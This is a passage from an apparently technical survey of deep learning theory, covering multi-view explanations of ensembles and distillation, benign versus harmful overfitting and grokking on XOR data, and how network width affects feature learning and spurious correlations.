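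The network now correctly classifies 90% of class 1 (all the multi-view examples and the single-view examples that contain v₁), so these examples contribute less and less to the gradient. Only the examples that contain v₂ alone still have a high loss. If there are few enough of them, the network memorises their noise before it learns v₂, for the same reason that it memorises examples with rare features. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%. With another random seed, v₂ might have had the head start. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the seed can determine which feature the network learns even if one feature is consistently somewhat stronger in the data.

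### The theorem

The formal model has k classes with two features each, and the theorem holds when k is large enough. The quantity μ is the share of single-view examples in the distribution that produces both the training set and new data (20% in the two-class example). The training set has k^1.2/μ examples, so about k^1.2 of them are single-view, or k^0.2 per class. With 1,000 classes, that would be about four per class.

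Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, gradient descent produces a network with these properties:

- its training error is exactly zero
- its test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ

The error is about half of μ because the network learns only one of the two features for almost every class, and half of the single-view examples contain only the other one. On those examples, faint features of other classes outweigh the network's response to the correct class, so the network misclassifies nearly all of them.

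Two neurons per class, one for each feature, would be enough to classify the data correctly, and the theorem covers networks with up to k neurons per class. The result covers only a number of training steps polynomial in k, so it does not show that the failure would persist with unlimited training.

Averaging several independently trained networks reduces the test error to at most 0.01μ according to the paper's introduction and to 0.001μ in the formal theorem. If each network has an even chance of learning a given feature, the chance that all ten networks in an ensemble miss it is 1 in 1,024.

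These results may have little bearing on data sets of realistic size. With the paper's sample parameters, a single-view example still contains its "missing" feature at a strength of about k^(−0.01), where k is the number of classes. That strength is 0.93 for 1,000 classes and doesn't fall to 0.1 until k reaches 10¹⁰⁰. The full theorems allow a wider range of parameters, but they also require a sufficiently large k.

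### Why distillation can recover the missed features

In knowledge distillation, a new network, the student, trains on the same images as before, but it learns partly to match the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. For an image labeled "cat", the teacher might output "90% cat, 10% car".

Consider a class 1 example that contains v₁, v₂ and a faint v₃. An ensemble that detects all four features gives outputs for the two classes in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that detects v₄ but not v₃ outputs zero for class 2. It classifies the example correctly, but its outputs don't match the ensemble's, so a gradient remains until it also detects v₃. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single student trained to match the ensemble's outputs reaches the same error bound as the ensemble. Gradient descent can therefore find all the features with this architecture and these training inputs, and it misses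 some only when it trains on the ordinary labels.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. Allen-Zhu and Li analyse two independently trained networks, one of which then continues training to match the other. This student keeps the features it has learned and adds those of its teacher. A feature is still missing only if both networks missed it, which has a probability of about a quarter, and the test error falls to at most 0.26μ. This theorem needs the additional assumption that the two features of a class are about equally strong.

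### Ensembles and distillation on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these procedures on real images. In the network names below, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider than standard the layers are. The figures are test accuracies. All the networks reached about 100% training accuracy.

| Data and network | One network | Ten averaged | Sum trained jointly | Ensemble distilled into one | Self-distilled |
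|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-28-2 | 95.22% | 96.33% | 95.02% | 96.16% | 95.78% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four networks) | 83.81% | 83.56% |

The distillation result is the most informative about whether training recovers the target function. A ResNet-28-2 that fits the CIFAR100 training labels perfectly reaches 76.38% test accuracy, while the same architecture trained on the same images with the ensemble's outputs as additional labels reaches 79.03%. So gradient descent can reach better weights, whether or not the multi-view model is the right explanation. The improvement does not show that the student gained whole features such as headlights, because the ensemble's outputs also carry other information, such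 as which classes resemble each other.

Averaging also removes a much smaller share of the errors on CIFAR100 than in the theorem. In the theorem, it removes at least 98% of a single network's errors. On CIFAR100, averaging ten ResNet-28-2 networks reduced the error from 23.62% to 18.87%, or by about a fifth. Most of the CIFAR100 errors therefore have some cause other than missed features, unless the classes have so many features that ten networks together still miss many of them.

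Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether different seeds are enough to make averaging useful. They generated data from Gaussian distributions, which have no multi-view structure, and labelled them with small networks. Averaging gave almost no improvement, even when they made 10% of the labels wrong, and even though accuracy varied more between seeds than on CIFAR. The benefit must therefore depend on some structure in the data, though we can't tell which from this comparison.

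### Why the joint-training figure matters

An ensemble of ten networks might do better than one network simply because it has ten times as many weights. If so, training the sum of the ten networks as a single model should work at least as well as training them separately.

For models with fixed random features, in which training only chooses how to combine the features, training the sum of several models improves accuracy. One such model had an accuracy of 31.90% on CIFAR100. Averaging ten of them gave 38.32%, training their sum gave 41.47%, and distilling the ensemble into one model gave no improvement. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves that averages of overparameterised random-feature models rapidly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters.

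By contrast, ordinary ResNet-28-2 networks trained jointly reached only 73.18%, eight points below the ensemble of separately trained networks. One explanation comes from the multi-view model. Jointly trained networks share one loss, so once any of them detects wheels, their summed output classifies most car pictures correctly and the gradient becomes small for all ten. When the networks train separately, each has to fit the data alone, and some do so by detecting headlights.

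However, this explanation predicts that joint training will do about as well as a single network, and the ResNet-28-2 result was three points worse. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found the same problem on ImageNet, where five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly. They attribute it to a flaw in the joint loss, which equals the members' average loss minus a term for how much their outputs differ. Training can increase this term by shifting the members' outputs in opposite directions. The shifts cancel in the average without adding useful variety, and the ensemble generalises poorly.

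To test this, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles to predict numerical values. When they subtracted a constant from each member's output in a way that left the ensemble's prediction unchanged, about half of the apparent variety typically disappeared. Leaving out a few members sharply increased the error of jointly trained ensembles but had little effect on the other ensembles. On CIFAR, jointly trained ensembles also had a larger gap between training and test loss.

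This weakens the argument from joint training, because if training a sum of networks has a problem of its own, the sum's poor accuracy doesn't show that a larger model can't match an ensemble. A single ResNet-28-10 reached 81.51%, slightly more than ten averaged ResNet-28-2 networks, with about 2.5 times as many weights as all ten combined. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) also found that larger single networks can match the robustness of ensembles and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. But neither result explains why networks that differ only in their seeds complement each other. Even at the larger size, averaging ten ResNet-28-10 networks raised accuracy by another three points.

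### Objections from self-distillation

If a student adds its teacher's features to its own, repeating the process should help further, because a student of the student would have features from three random starts. The share of missing features would fall from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three rounds on CIFAR10. In one setting, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then was 95.58% after the second and 95.62% after the third. Accuracy in most other settings also fluctuated after the first round. The paper concludes that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation. It also reports that a student always did worse than the ensemble that taught it, although the theorem gives both the same error bound.

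The prediction is hard to test here because the model implies that the second round should add half as much as the first, or about 0.12 points, and the standard deviations over three runs were between 0.05 and 0.15 points. With stronger data augmentation and the same weight on the teacher's outputs, accuracy rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. *Understanding the gains from repeated self-distillation* cites further gains from repetition with another architecture, DenseNet, on both CIFAR data sets. Allen-Zhu and Li had reported that repeating self-distillation adds very little. Diminishing gains fit their model, but it doesn't predict that a second round will undo the gain from the first, as happened in the setting above.

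In the theorem, self-distillation improves accuracy about half as much as distilling an ensemble does. But on CIFAR100, across the six architectures that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, it achieved between 66% and 93% of the improvement from distilling an ensemble. Self-distillation may therefore have some benefit besides combining the features of two networks.

Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR10, the minima were flatter after one round but did not get consistently flatter with further rounds, which fits the accuracies. But on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, the first student's minimum was sharper than its teacher's by both of their measures, even though the student was more accurate (95.94% against 95.23%).

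*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (Jeong and Chung, 2025) explains self-distillation as label averaging. It gives conditions under which repeated rounds of distillation reach 100% accuracy on new data even when some training labels are wrong. This may account for gains on badly labelled data, but Allen-Zhu and Li consider the CIFAR labels almost free of errors.

### Looking for the features themselves

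All these comparisons measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how many features an image contains. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained more direct evidence by training new networks on the intermediate outputs of a trained one. These outputs consist of channels, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. In one case, networks trained on all 64 channels had a test accuracy of 76.12%, and networks trained on only eight reached 69.21%. Many images can thus be classified from different small sets of patterns. An ensemble of eight networks, each trained on a different eighth of the channels, reached 78.20%, close to the 79.63% of an ensemble in which every network had all the channels. But Allen-Zhu and Li chose which channels each network received, so the experiment shows that the data contain redundant information, not that ordinary training ignores some of it.

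Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) tested the model more directly in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR10 images. They defined a network's features as the main directions in which the activity of its last hidden layer varies, matched these features across networks, and counted how many were present in each test image.

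The results supported part of the multi-view account. The networks learned different features, and those that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes. But the account also implies that images with more features are easier to classify, since every network should recognise at least one of them. Jiang and colleagues instead found that the images most networks classified correctly had few features, while images with many features were often unusual specimens or views. They propose that easy images contain a few very common features, which nearly all networks learn, and hard images contain many rare ones, which only some networks learn.

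This is strong evidence against the 80/10/10 picture if their features correspond to those in the theory. A direction in the last layer need not match a visible part such as a wheel. The count also includes features of every class, so an image that partly resembles several classes could have a high count without containing several sufficient features of its own class.

Tests on new tasks also suggest that separately trained networks learn different things. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) joined the internal features of networks that differed only in their random seeds. This helped little on the original task, but when the task or the data changed, the joined features worked substantially better than those of a single network of the same total size. Their explanation is essentially the same as in the multi-view model, that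 training does not accumulate features that no longer improve performance on the training data.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same effect even when the single network had more parameters than the joined ones. Training image classifiers to have dissimilar internal features improved the results considerably further, which suggests that changing the seed alone leaves some useful features undiscovered. In language models, the same method did no better than changing the seed. These experiments show that one network's features are less useful for new tasks than those of several joined networks. Determining whether the single network lacks a particular feature or contains it without using it requires measurements inside the network.

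## Proofs on XOR data: too much noise or too little training

In XOR (short for "exclusive or") data, the label of a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) depends on whether their signs agree. Suppose the label is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other.

If opposite points are equally likely, every linear rule has exactly 50% accuracy on such data. Replacing x with −x changes the sign of w·x but not the correct label, so a linear rule that is right about (1, 1) is wrong about (−1, −1), and the same holds for every other pair of opposite points. This is why XOR has become a standard test. A network with higher accuracy must have neurons that detect combinations of the two coordinates, and in the proofs it has to find those two directions among many irrelevant ones.

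Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the target:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

The two positive terms add up to |x₁ + x₂| and the two negative ones to |x₁ − x₂|. The output is 2 at (1, 1), −2 at (1, −1), and 2.5 − 3.5 = −1 at (3, −0.5). The output has the correct sign everywhere except on the axes, where it is zero. Each neuron detects one of four directions, so without the neuron for (−1, −1), the output at that point would be zero.

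### A threshold between benign and harmful overfitting

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, build this rule into inputs made of two patches of d numbers each. One patch holds the signal, which is u or −u if the correct label is +1, and v or −v if it is −1. The vectors u and v have the same length s, the signal strength, and in the simplest case they are perpendicular. The other patch holds random noise. Each noise coordinate has a typical size of σ_p, so the whole noise vector has a length of about σ_p·√d.

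A small share p of the labels are wrong in both the training set and new data, so even the target function has a test error of p. When a network fits the noisy training set perfectly, the overfitting is benign if the network's test error is still close to p and harmful if it is clearly higher.

The network has m neurons that count towards +1 and m that count towards −1, all with ordinary ReLUs. Gradient descent trains only the first layer. Meng and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for some positive constants C₁ to C₄:

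- the training loss falls below any chosen positive level
- if n·s⁴ is at least C₁·σ_p⁴·d, the test error is at most p + e^(−C₂·n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d))
- if n·s⁴ is at most C₃·σ_p⁴·d, the test error is at least p + C₄

Training error reaches zero. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so once the average loss over n examples is below 0.69/n, none of them can be misclassified. The network also fits every wrong label, on both sides of the threshold.

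Suppose there are 100 examples, patches of 10,000 numbers and σ_p = 1. The ratio n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d) is then 0.16 for a signal strength of 2 and 6.25 for a signal strength of 5. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so we can't tell whether 0.16 is low enough for harmful overfitting or 6.25 is high enough for benign overfitting. Doubling the signal strength multiplies the ratio by 16, whereas doubling the number of examples only doubles it.

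### Where the threshold comes from

The activation functions in the earlier patch-data proofs amplified any early lead that signal had over noise, or noise over signal. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so signal and noise grow together in a fixed proportion.

Consider a neuron that counts towards +1 and responds to u. Leaving out constants, the earlier growth equations now give a rate of s² for its response to u and σ_p²·d/n for its response to the noise in one particular training example. By the time the noise response reaches 1, which is roughly what it takes to fit the example, the signal response is

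n·s²/(σ_p²·d)

A new example contains the signal but has different noise. The neuron's weights by then include a sum of about n memorised noise vectors, which overlaps slightly with any new noise vector by chance. The typical size of the resulting noise response is √(n/d). The network classifies new examples correctly if the signal response is well above this noise response, and the square of their ratio is n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d).

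| With n = 100, d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 | Signal strength 2 | Signal strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the noise of a training example | 1 | 1 |
| Response to the signal | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Typical response to new noise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal response divided by new-noise response, squared | 0.16 | 6.25 |

In both columns, the network fits its training examples mainly by memorising their noise. Meng and colleagues prove that, on both sides of the threshold, the network's output on a training example comes almost entirely from that example's own noise. A network that memorises noise can therefore still recover the target function. In the right-hand column, the signal response is only a quarter of the memorised response, but on new data the memorised response is absent and the signal response is larger than what else remains.

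### The same threshold for linear labels

The analysis goes back to Cao, Chen and colleagues' *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). Their data have a single signal vector, which appears as μ in positive examples and −μ in negative ones, so a linear rule is enough to classify them. They write each neuron's weights as the sum of its initial weights, a multiple of the signal, and a multiple of each training example's noise vector. Gradient descent changes only these multiples, so one can follow training by tracking them.

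Cao and colleagues use the activation function max(0, z)^q with q above 2. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the length of the signal divided by the length of the noise vector. The network learns the signal if n·SNR^q is large enough and memorises the noise if n·SNR^q is small enough. In each case, its response to the other component stays near the initial level. Shen and colleagues' condition for learning a feature before memorising has the same form.

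Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced this activation function with the ordinary ReLU and added wrong labels. They arrived at the threshold that Meng and colleagues later found for XOR, with a test error of at least p + 0.1 on the harmful side. The change of activation function makes a large difference. With 100 examples and q = 3, the signal has to be about a fifth as long as the noise vector for n·SNR^q to reach 1. With the ordinary ReLU and d = 10,000, a signal about 3% as long brings n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d) to 1. (The comparison ignores constants, and the theorem for q = 3 requires a much larger d.)

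Kou and colleagues prove that no example's gradient is ever more than a constant factor larger than another's. All noise vectors have nearly the same length, so the network memorises all examples at a similar pace. This helps to protect the signal from wrong labels, which push the neurons in the opposite direction. If the network fitted the correctly labelled examples first, only the wrong ones would still have a large gradient, and they would do the most damage. With gradients of similar size, the correctly labelled examples outweigh the wrong ones throughout training, as long as only a small share of labels are wrong.

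For XOR data, Meng and colleagues show that the gradients of any two examples differ by a factor of at most about 2. Their main theorem therefore requires the cosine of the angle between u and v to be below ½. When the cosine is larger, a neuron that detects u also responds strongly to v. Another theorem covers that case, but it assumes larger initial weights and much larger patches. Its two conditions no longer depend on the number of examples, and the theorem doesn't cover the cases that fall between them.

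XOR has the same threshold as a linear task in the sense that the amount of data required scales in the same way with signal strength, noise and dimension. The constants can differ between the two results, so XOR may still need more data. The theorem requires few neurons, since m only has to exceed a multiple of log n.

### Evidence outside the theorem's conditions

The theorem requires d to be at least about n², up to logarithmic factors, so the example with 100 training inputs and 10,000 numbers per patch is at the limit of this condition. Simulations suggest that the pattern holds more widely. In the conference version of their paper, Meng, Zou and Cao (2024) trained networks on between 4 and 598 examples with d = 200, far below n² in most cases, and with 10% wrong labels. Combinations of n and σ_p⁴·d/s⁴ with equal accuracy lay on straight lines, as they should if the ratio n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d)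 determines accuracy. In Kou and colleagues' simulation of the linear task, with 20 examples, d = 100 and a signal strength of 5, the training loss approached zero while the test error reached 10%, the share of wrong labels.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* derives a more general threshold for class-dependent noise. In that setting, accuracy on the rare examples of one class can fall when the other classes get more training data, because the noise memorised from the larger classes outweighs the noise memorised from the smaller one.

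### Longer training does not repair harmful overfitting

The signal response and the memorised responses grow in proportion, so further training increases both without changing which is larger on new data. Kou and colleagues state that their bounds on test error still hold after the training loss has become small, up to a maximum number of steps. This maximum can be any polynomial in n, d, m and the inverse of the target loss, divided by the step size. Meng and colleagues bound the signal response over a similar period for XOR.

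For practical purposes this failure is permanent, although neither proof covers unlimited training. The remedy is a stronger signal, weaker noise or more examples. The theorem stops applying once n² exceeds d, so it covers only a limited increase in the number of examples, n.

### A perfect fit after a single step

A network can also fail on XOR data with a strong signal if training stops too early. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data without patches. Each input is one of four cluster centres plus random noise in all d coordinates. The centres ±μ₁ have the label +1, and the centres ±μ₂, which are perpendicular to ±μ₁, have the label −1. A small constant share of the training labels are wrong. Gradient descent again trains only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network.

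With high probability, the following holds for n training examples and a large constant C:

- from the first step to step √n, the network classifies every training example as labelled, including those with wrong labels
- after the first step, its test error is close to 50%
- from step C·n^0.01 to step √n, its test error is close to zero

Xu and colleagues measure test error against the correct labels, so the best possible value is zero. The lower limit on training steps, C·n^0.01, hardly depends on the number of examples n, since n^0.01 is only 1.15 for a million examples. In effect, the network needs a constant number of steps to recover from its initial failure.

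This is a case of grokking, in which a network first fits its training set while its test accuracy is no better than chance, and classifies new examples almost perfectly only after further training. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on small algorithmic tasks. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, is central to several explanations of grokking. Xu and colleagues' network groks without weight decay, so gradient descent alone can be enough to cause grokking.

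### Why the first step gives a linear rule

The initial weights in this theorem are so small that the first step overwrites them. After that step, each neuron's weights are approximately a multiple of

the sum of yᵢ·xᵢ over the training examples that activated it at the start

The neuron's output weight, which is positive or negative at random, determines the sign of this multiple. Each random neuron responds to a different half, roughly, of the examples, but these differences average out over many neurons. Let z be the inner product of an input x with the sum of yᵢ·xᵢ over all training examples. Neurons with positive output weights together contribute something proportional to max(0, z), and those with negative output weights contribute the same multiple of −max(0, −z). These add up to a multiple of z, so the ReLUs cancel and the network computes a linear rule, the sign of z.

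This rule fits the training set because the inputs have so many coordinates. For a training example xₖ, the sum contains the term yₖ·(xₖ·xₖ), which has the sign of the given label and a size of about d. The other terms are small because different inputs are almost perpendicular. With 100 examples, the bound that Xu and colleagues prove limits the other 99 terms to about 2% of the example's own term. The rule therefore reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new XOR data is only 50%, because it is linear.

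### How the neurons find the cluster centres

Random initialization leaves small differences between neurons, and later steps amplify them. Suppose slightly more examples from the μ₁ cluster than from the −μ₁ cluster initially activate a neuron with a positive output weight. After the first step, the neuron leans slightly towards μ₁. In the next steps, nearly all correctly labelled examples from the μ₁ cluster activate it, but only about half of those from the −μ₁ cluster do. The μ₁ examples therefore have a larger combined effect on its weights at every step, which keeps moving the neuron towards μ₁.

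The same neuron makes little progress along μ₂. Examples from the μ₂ and −μ₂ clusters have the label −1 and push the neuron away whenever they activate it. If the neuron leans towards either cluster, that cluster's examples push it back.

Xu and colleagues prove that the average response of such neurons to μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps. The responses to the μ₂ clusters start at a similar size but grow at about √(log n/n) times that rate, which is 0.03 times for 10,000 examples. Neurons with negative output weights line up with μ₂ or −μ₂ in the same way. The network eventually has neurons for all four centres, as in the four-neuron solution, and keeps the memorised noise that lets it fit the wrong labels.

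### What the early failure depends on

The signal in this theorem is far stronger than in the cases of harmful overfitting. The theorem's assumptions imply that n times the fourth power of the signal strength, divided by d, is at least n^2.02. If the threshold from the patch model carries over, the data is well within the benign range. The network fails at first because it has not trained long enough to develop separate detectors.

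The effect also disappears when the signal is too strong. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett on the same kind of data with more widely separated clusters. In that setting, the network learns the target while its training error is still close to the share of wrong labels, so it generalises before it overfits.

Together, the assumptions require d to exceed n^5.02, which is more than ten billion coordinates for 100 examples. The step size must also be large compared with the initial weights. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that a smaller step size delayed both the perfect fit and the later improvement but did not remove the gap between them.

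*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports a longer delay under ordinary conditions. A network with 2,048 neurons and the default initial weights of the PyTorch software library had overfitted XOR cluster data by the fifth pass through the training set, but began to generalise only around the 80th. A separate network with three neurons learned three of the four feature directions. The paper proves that the delay disappears if the large network starts from features that a smaller, weaker one has already learned. This supports the account above, in which the missing detectors cause the delay.

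Training error is zero in both this temporary failure and harmful overfitting, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If test accuracy rises with further training, the failure was temporary, but if it stays low, the cause may be either harmful overfitting or a long delay. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers training only up to step √n, which is step 100 for 10,000 examples, so it does not establish that the good solution lasts. Meng and colleagues contrast this with their own result, which covers training until the loss has converged.

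### Ordinary SGD can learn XOR

All the networks so far were trained on the same n examples at every step. Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studies SGD with a new batch of examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. Each input consists of d random values of +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁·x₂ (the minus sign only swaps the names of the classes). SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network at once, as practitioners do.

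Glasgow proves that the loss on new data tends to zero as d grows, and that SGD needs only about d times a power of log d examples. Kernel methods, which only learn how to combine a fixed set of features, need about d². If d is 10,000, kernel methods need about 100 million examples, while SGD needs about 10,000 times a power of log d. SGD needs fewer because it learns the features themselves.

A neuron's weights initially point in a random direction, and only about 1/√d of their length lies in the plane of x₁ and x₂. For d = 10,000 that is 1%. The proof shows how this part grows. Flipping the signs of x₁ and x₂ in an input, while leaving the other coordinates unchanged, doesn't change the label. The effects of the original and flipped inputs on the neuron's weights in the plane cancel if the neuron responds to both, but not if it responds to only one. It responds to only one when x₁ and x₂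 contribute more to its response than all the other coordinates together, and the probability of this is proportional to the size of the part that lies in the plane.

The useful part of the weights therefore grows exponentially. In Glasgow's approximation, the rate is about 0.4 per unit of training time (steps times step size), and the component along the other class's direction shrinks at the same rate. Growing from 1% to the full length of the weights would take about 12 units, or about 17 units for a million coordinates. The approximation becomes less accurate towards the end, which the full proof handles separately.

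Once the useful directions dominate, SGD balances the four clusters. The cluster that the network classifies least confidently has the largest gradient, so the network's response to it grows fastest. Because both layers are trained, a neuron that has found a useful direction also gets a larger output weight, which makes it grow faster than the other neurons. Glasgow notes that the proof would not work with fixed output weights.

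The result agrees with the threshold for patch data, at least informally. In Glasgow's data, the signal has length √2 and each noise coordinate has size 1, so n·s⁴/(σ_p⁴·d) is 4n/d. The threshold then requires a number of examples proportional to d. Meng and colleagues make a similar comparison but warn that it isn't rigorous, because their theorem requires d to be at least about n².

Glasgow's theorem shows that ordinary SGD can learn XOR when the data has no shortcut. The difficulty of XOR alone therefore does not explain the failure that LaBonte and Muthukumar prove, in which a network neglects XOR after a linear shortcut is added to the data.

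### Inputs close to the boundary

In Glasgow's data, every input is well away from the boundary between the classes, because x₁ and x₂ are always +1 or −1. Real classes often overlap or nearly touch, as handwritten 4s and 9s do. Braun and Imaizumi's *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) extends the proof to normally distributed coordinates, where x₁ or x₂ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

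Individual neurons now grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi follow four groups of neurons, one for each direction. They prove that the groups stay nearly equal in total strength while the neurons within them differ. For later training, they approximate the whole network by a multiple of the four-neuron formula. They again use about d times a power of log d examples.

The guarantee on the loss is much weaker than before. The bound is proportional to 1/√(log log d), a factor that is 0.62 for a million coordinates and still 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. It is weak because the network can't classify inputs near the boundary with high confidence, even when it has learned the right directions.

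The guarantee on classification is more informative. For any fixed ε > 0, if d is large enough, the trained network almost certainly classifies a new input correctly when |x₁| and |x₂| both exceed ε. About 15% of inputs have x₁ or x₂ within 0.1 of zero, and about 1.6% have one within 0.01. In Braun and Imaizumi's simulations, the network misclassified only points extremely close to the boundary.

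## Whether a larger network helps: proofs and experiments that point in different directions

To compute XOR, a network needs a neuron for each of four directions, and a larger network is more likely to start with random weights close to all four. But it can also memorise more training examples, which makes it easier to fit the data without learning the target function. Either effect can dominate, depending on the data.

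### The XOR detection problem

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, turned XOR into a detection task. Each input is a list of pairs, and every pair is either a positive pattern, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), or a negative pattern, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The label is +1 if a positive pattern occurs anywhere in the list, and −1 otherwise.

The network has k channels that count towards +1 and k that count towards −1. Each channel applies its two weights and a ReLU to every pair and outputs only the largest result. The smallest network that can express the target has k = 2, for example with weights (3, 3) and (−3, −3) in the positive channels and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the negative channels. A positive pattern then adds 6 to the output, while the negative patterns subtract at most 4 in total.

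Brutzkus and Globerson trained such networks on what they call a decoy set. Every positive example contains all four patterns, and every negative example contains both negative ones. To fit this set, a network needs to detect only one pattern of each kind. Suppose both positive channels have weights (3, 3) and both negative channels have weights (1, −1). The output is then 8 on every positive training example and −4 on every negative one. But the output is also −4 on a new input that contains (−1, −1) and both negative patterns, although the correct label is +1.

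They prove two results for gradient descent on decoy sets:

- with k = 2, it reaches a global minimum that misses the target with a probability of at least about 33/48, or 69%
- with k of at least 120, it reaches a global minimum that agrees with the target on every possible input, with a probability of more than 99%

Training error is zero in both cases. The small network's failure is permanent because training uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every output has the correct sign and is large enough in magnitude. The gradient is then also zero, so the weights stop changing.

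The small network fails because it starts with too few random directions. Each positive channel initially responds most strongly to one of the four patterns. If that pattern is (1, 1), gradient descent keeps moving the channel towards it, since every positive training example contains it. The channel never becomes a detector for (−1, −1), and with only two positive channels, often the other doesn't either. With k = 120, between 39 and 81 positive channels almost certainly start out responding most to one of the two positive patterns, so both patterns get detectors. These channels cluster around the two patterns, so the additional ones are mostly near-copies.

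On plain XOR, the network with k = 2 fails at least 75% of the time. Because the training set contains all four points, the network misclassifies a training point whenever it fails, so the failure shows up in the training error.

Extra neurons did not have this benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, where networks with many more neurons than necessary still learned only one feature for most classes. The activation function probably explains the difference. Unlike their smoothed ReLU, an ordinary ReLU does not amplify small initial advantages, so the detectors for both positive patterns grow at the same rate.

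### What the small network's failure costs

Suppose 98% of the examples in each class have the decoy property, and we want a test error below 0.5% with a probability of at least 95%. The large network needs only two training examples, one from each class, while the small one needs at least 129. With fewer, the chance that the whole training set is a decoy set is still above 7%, and the small network fails on 69% of such sets, so its overall failure probability is about 5%.

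This gap depends on how common decoy examples are. When they make up 92% of the data, the gap is between 2 examples and at least 17, for a less demanding target. At 70% or below, the theorem does not guarantee any gap. The errors can also be rare, since in the 98% case the theorem guarantees only that a failed network misclassifies about 0.5% of new inputs.

Simulations suggest that the effect doesn't require a pure decoy set. Brutzkus and Globerson trained networks with between 4 and 200 channels in total on sets of 12 examples. Nearly every set included some non-decoy examples. Test error fell as the number of channels grew, even among runs that reached zero training error. Only 62 of 100 runs reached zero training error with 4 channels, while all 100 did with 20 or more.

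They also tested the idea on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 120 channels, grouped its filters into four clusters, and used the four cluster centres as the filters of a small network. Once its other weights were trained, this small network was nearly as accurate as the large one and more accurate than a four-channel network trained from random weights. Four filters are therefore almost enough, but gradient descent doesn't find such good ones when it starts from only four random filters. The test doesn't identify which patterns in the digits the randomly initialised four-channel network missed.

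Adding neurons does not always remove bad local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) studies networks trained to match another network that has three ReLU neurons and two inputs. When the output weights are positive, there is a local minimum with a loss above zero no matter how many neurons the trained network has. In wider networks, several neurons coincide at this minimum. The theorem doesn't establish how often gradient descent ends up there, but if it did end up there, the failure would be visible in the training loss.

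### Larger networks and shortcuts

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which larger networks did worse on minority groups. The data in these experiments contain a shortcut, whereas none of the patterns in XOR detection is one.

The experiments used two image data sets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. The smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, each make up about 1% of their training set.

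For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pre-trained network and then a layer of up to 10,000 random ReLU neurons, and trained only the output weights. They used the same kind of random layer on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority group.

Most of their experiments used reweighting, which gives more weight to the loss on examples from small groups so that all groups count equally. They measured worst-group error, which is the highest test error of any group.

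| Worst-group test error | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | Any size, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The large models had zero training error, even on the minority groups, while the best small models had worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Average test error still fell as model size increased, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

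### The cost of memorising the minority

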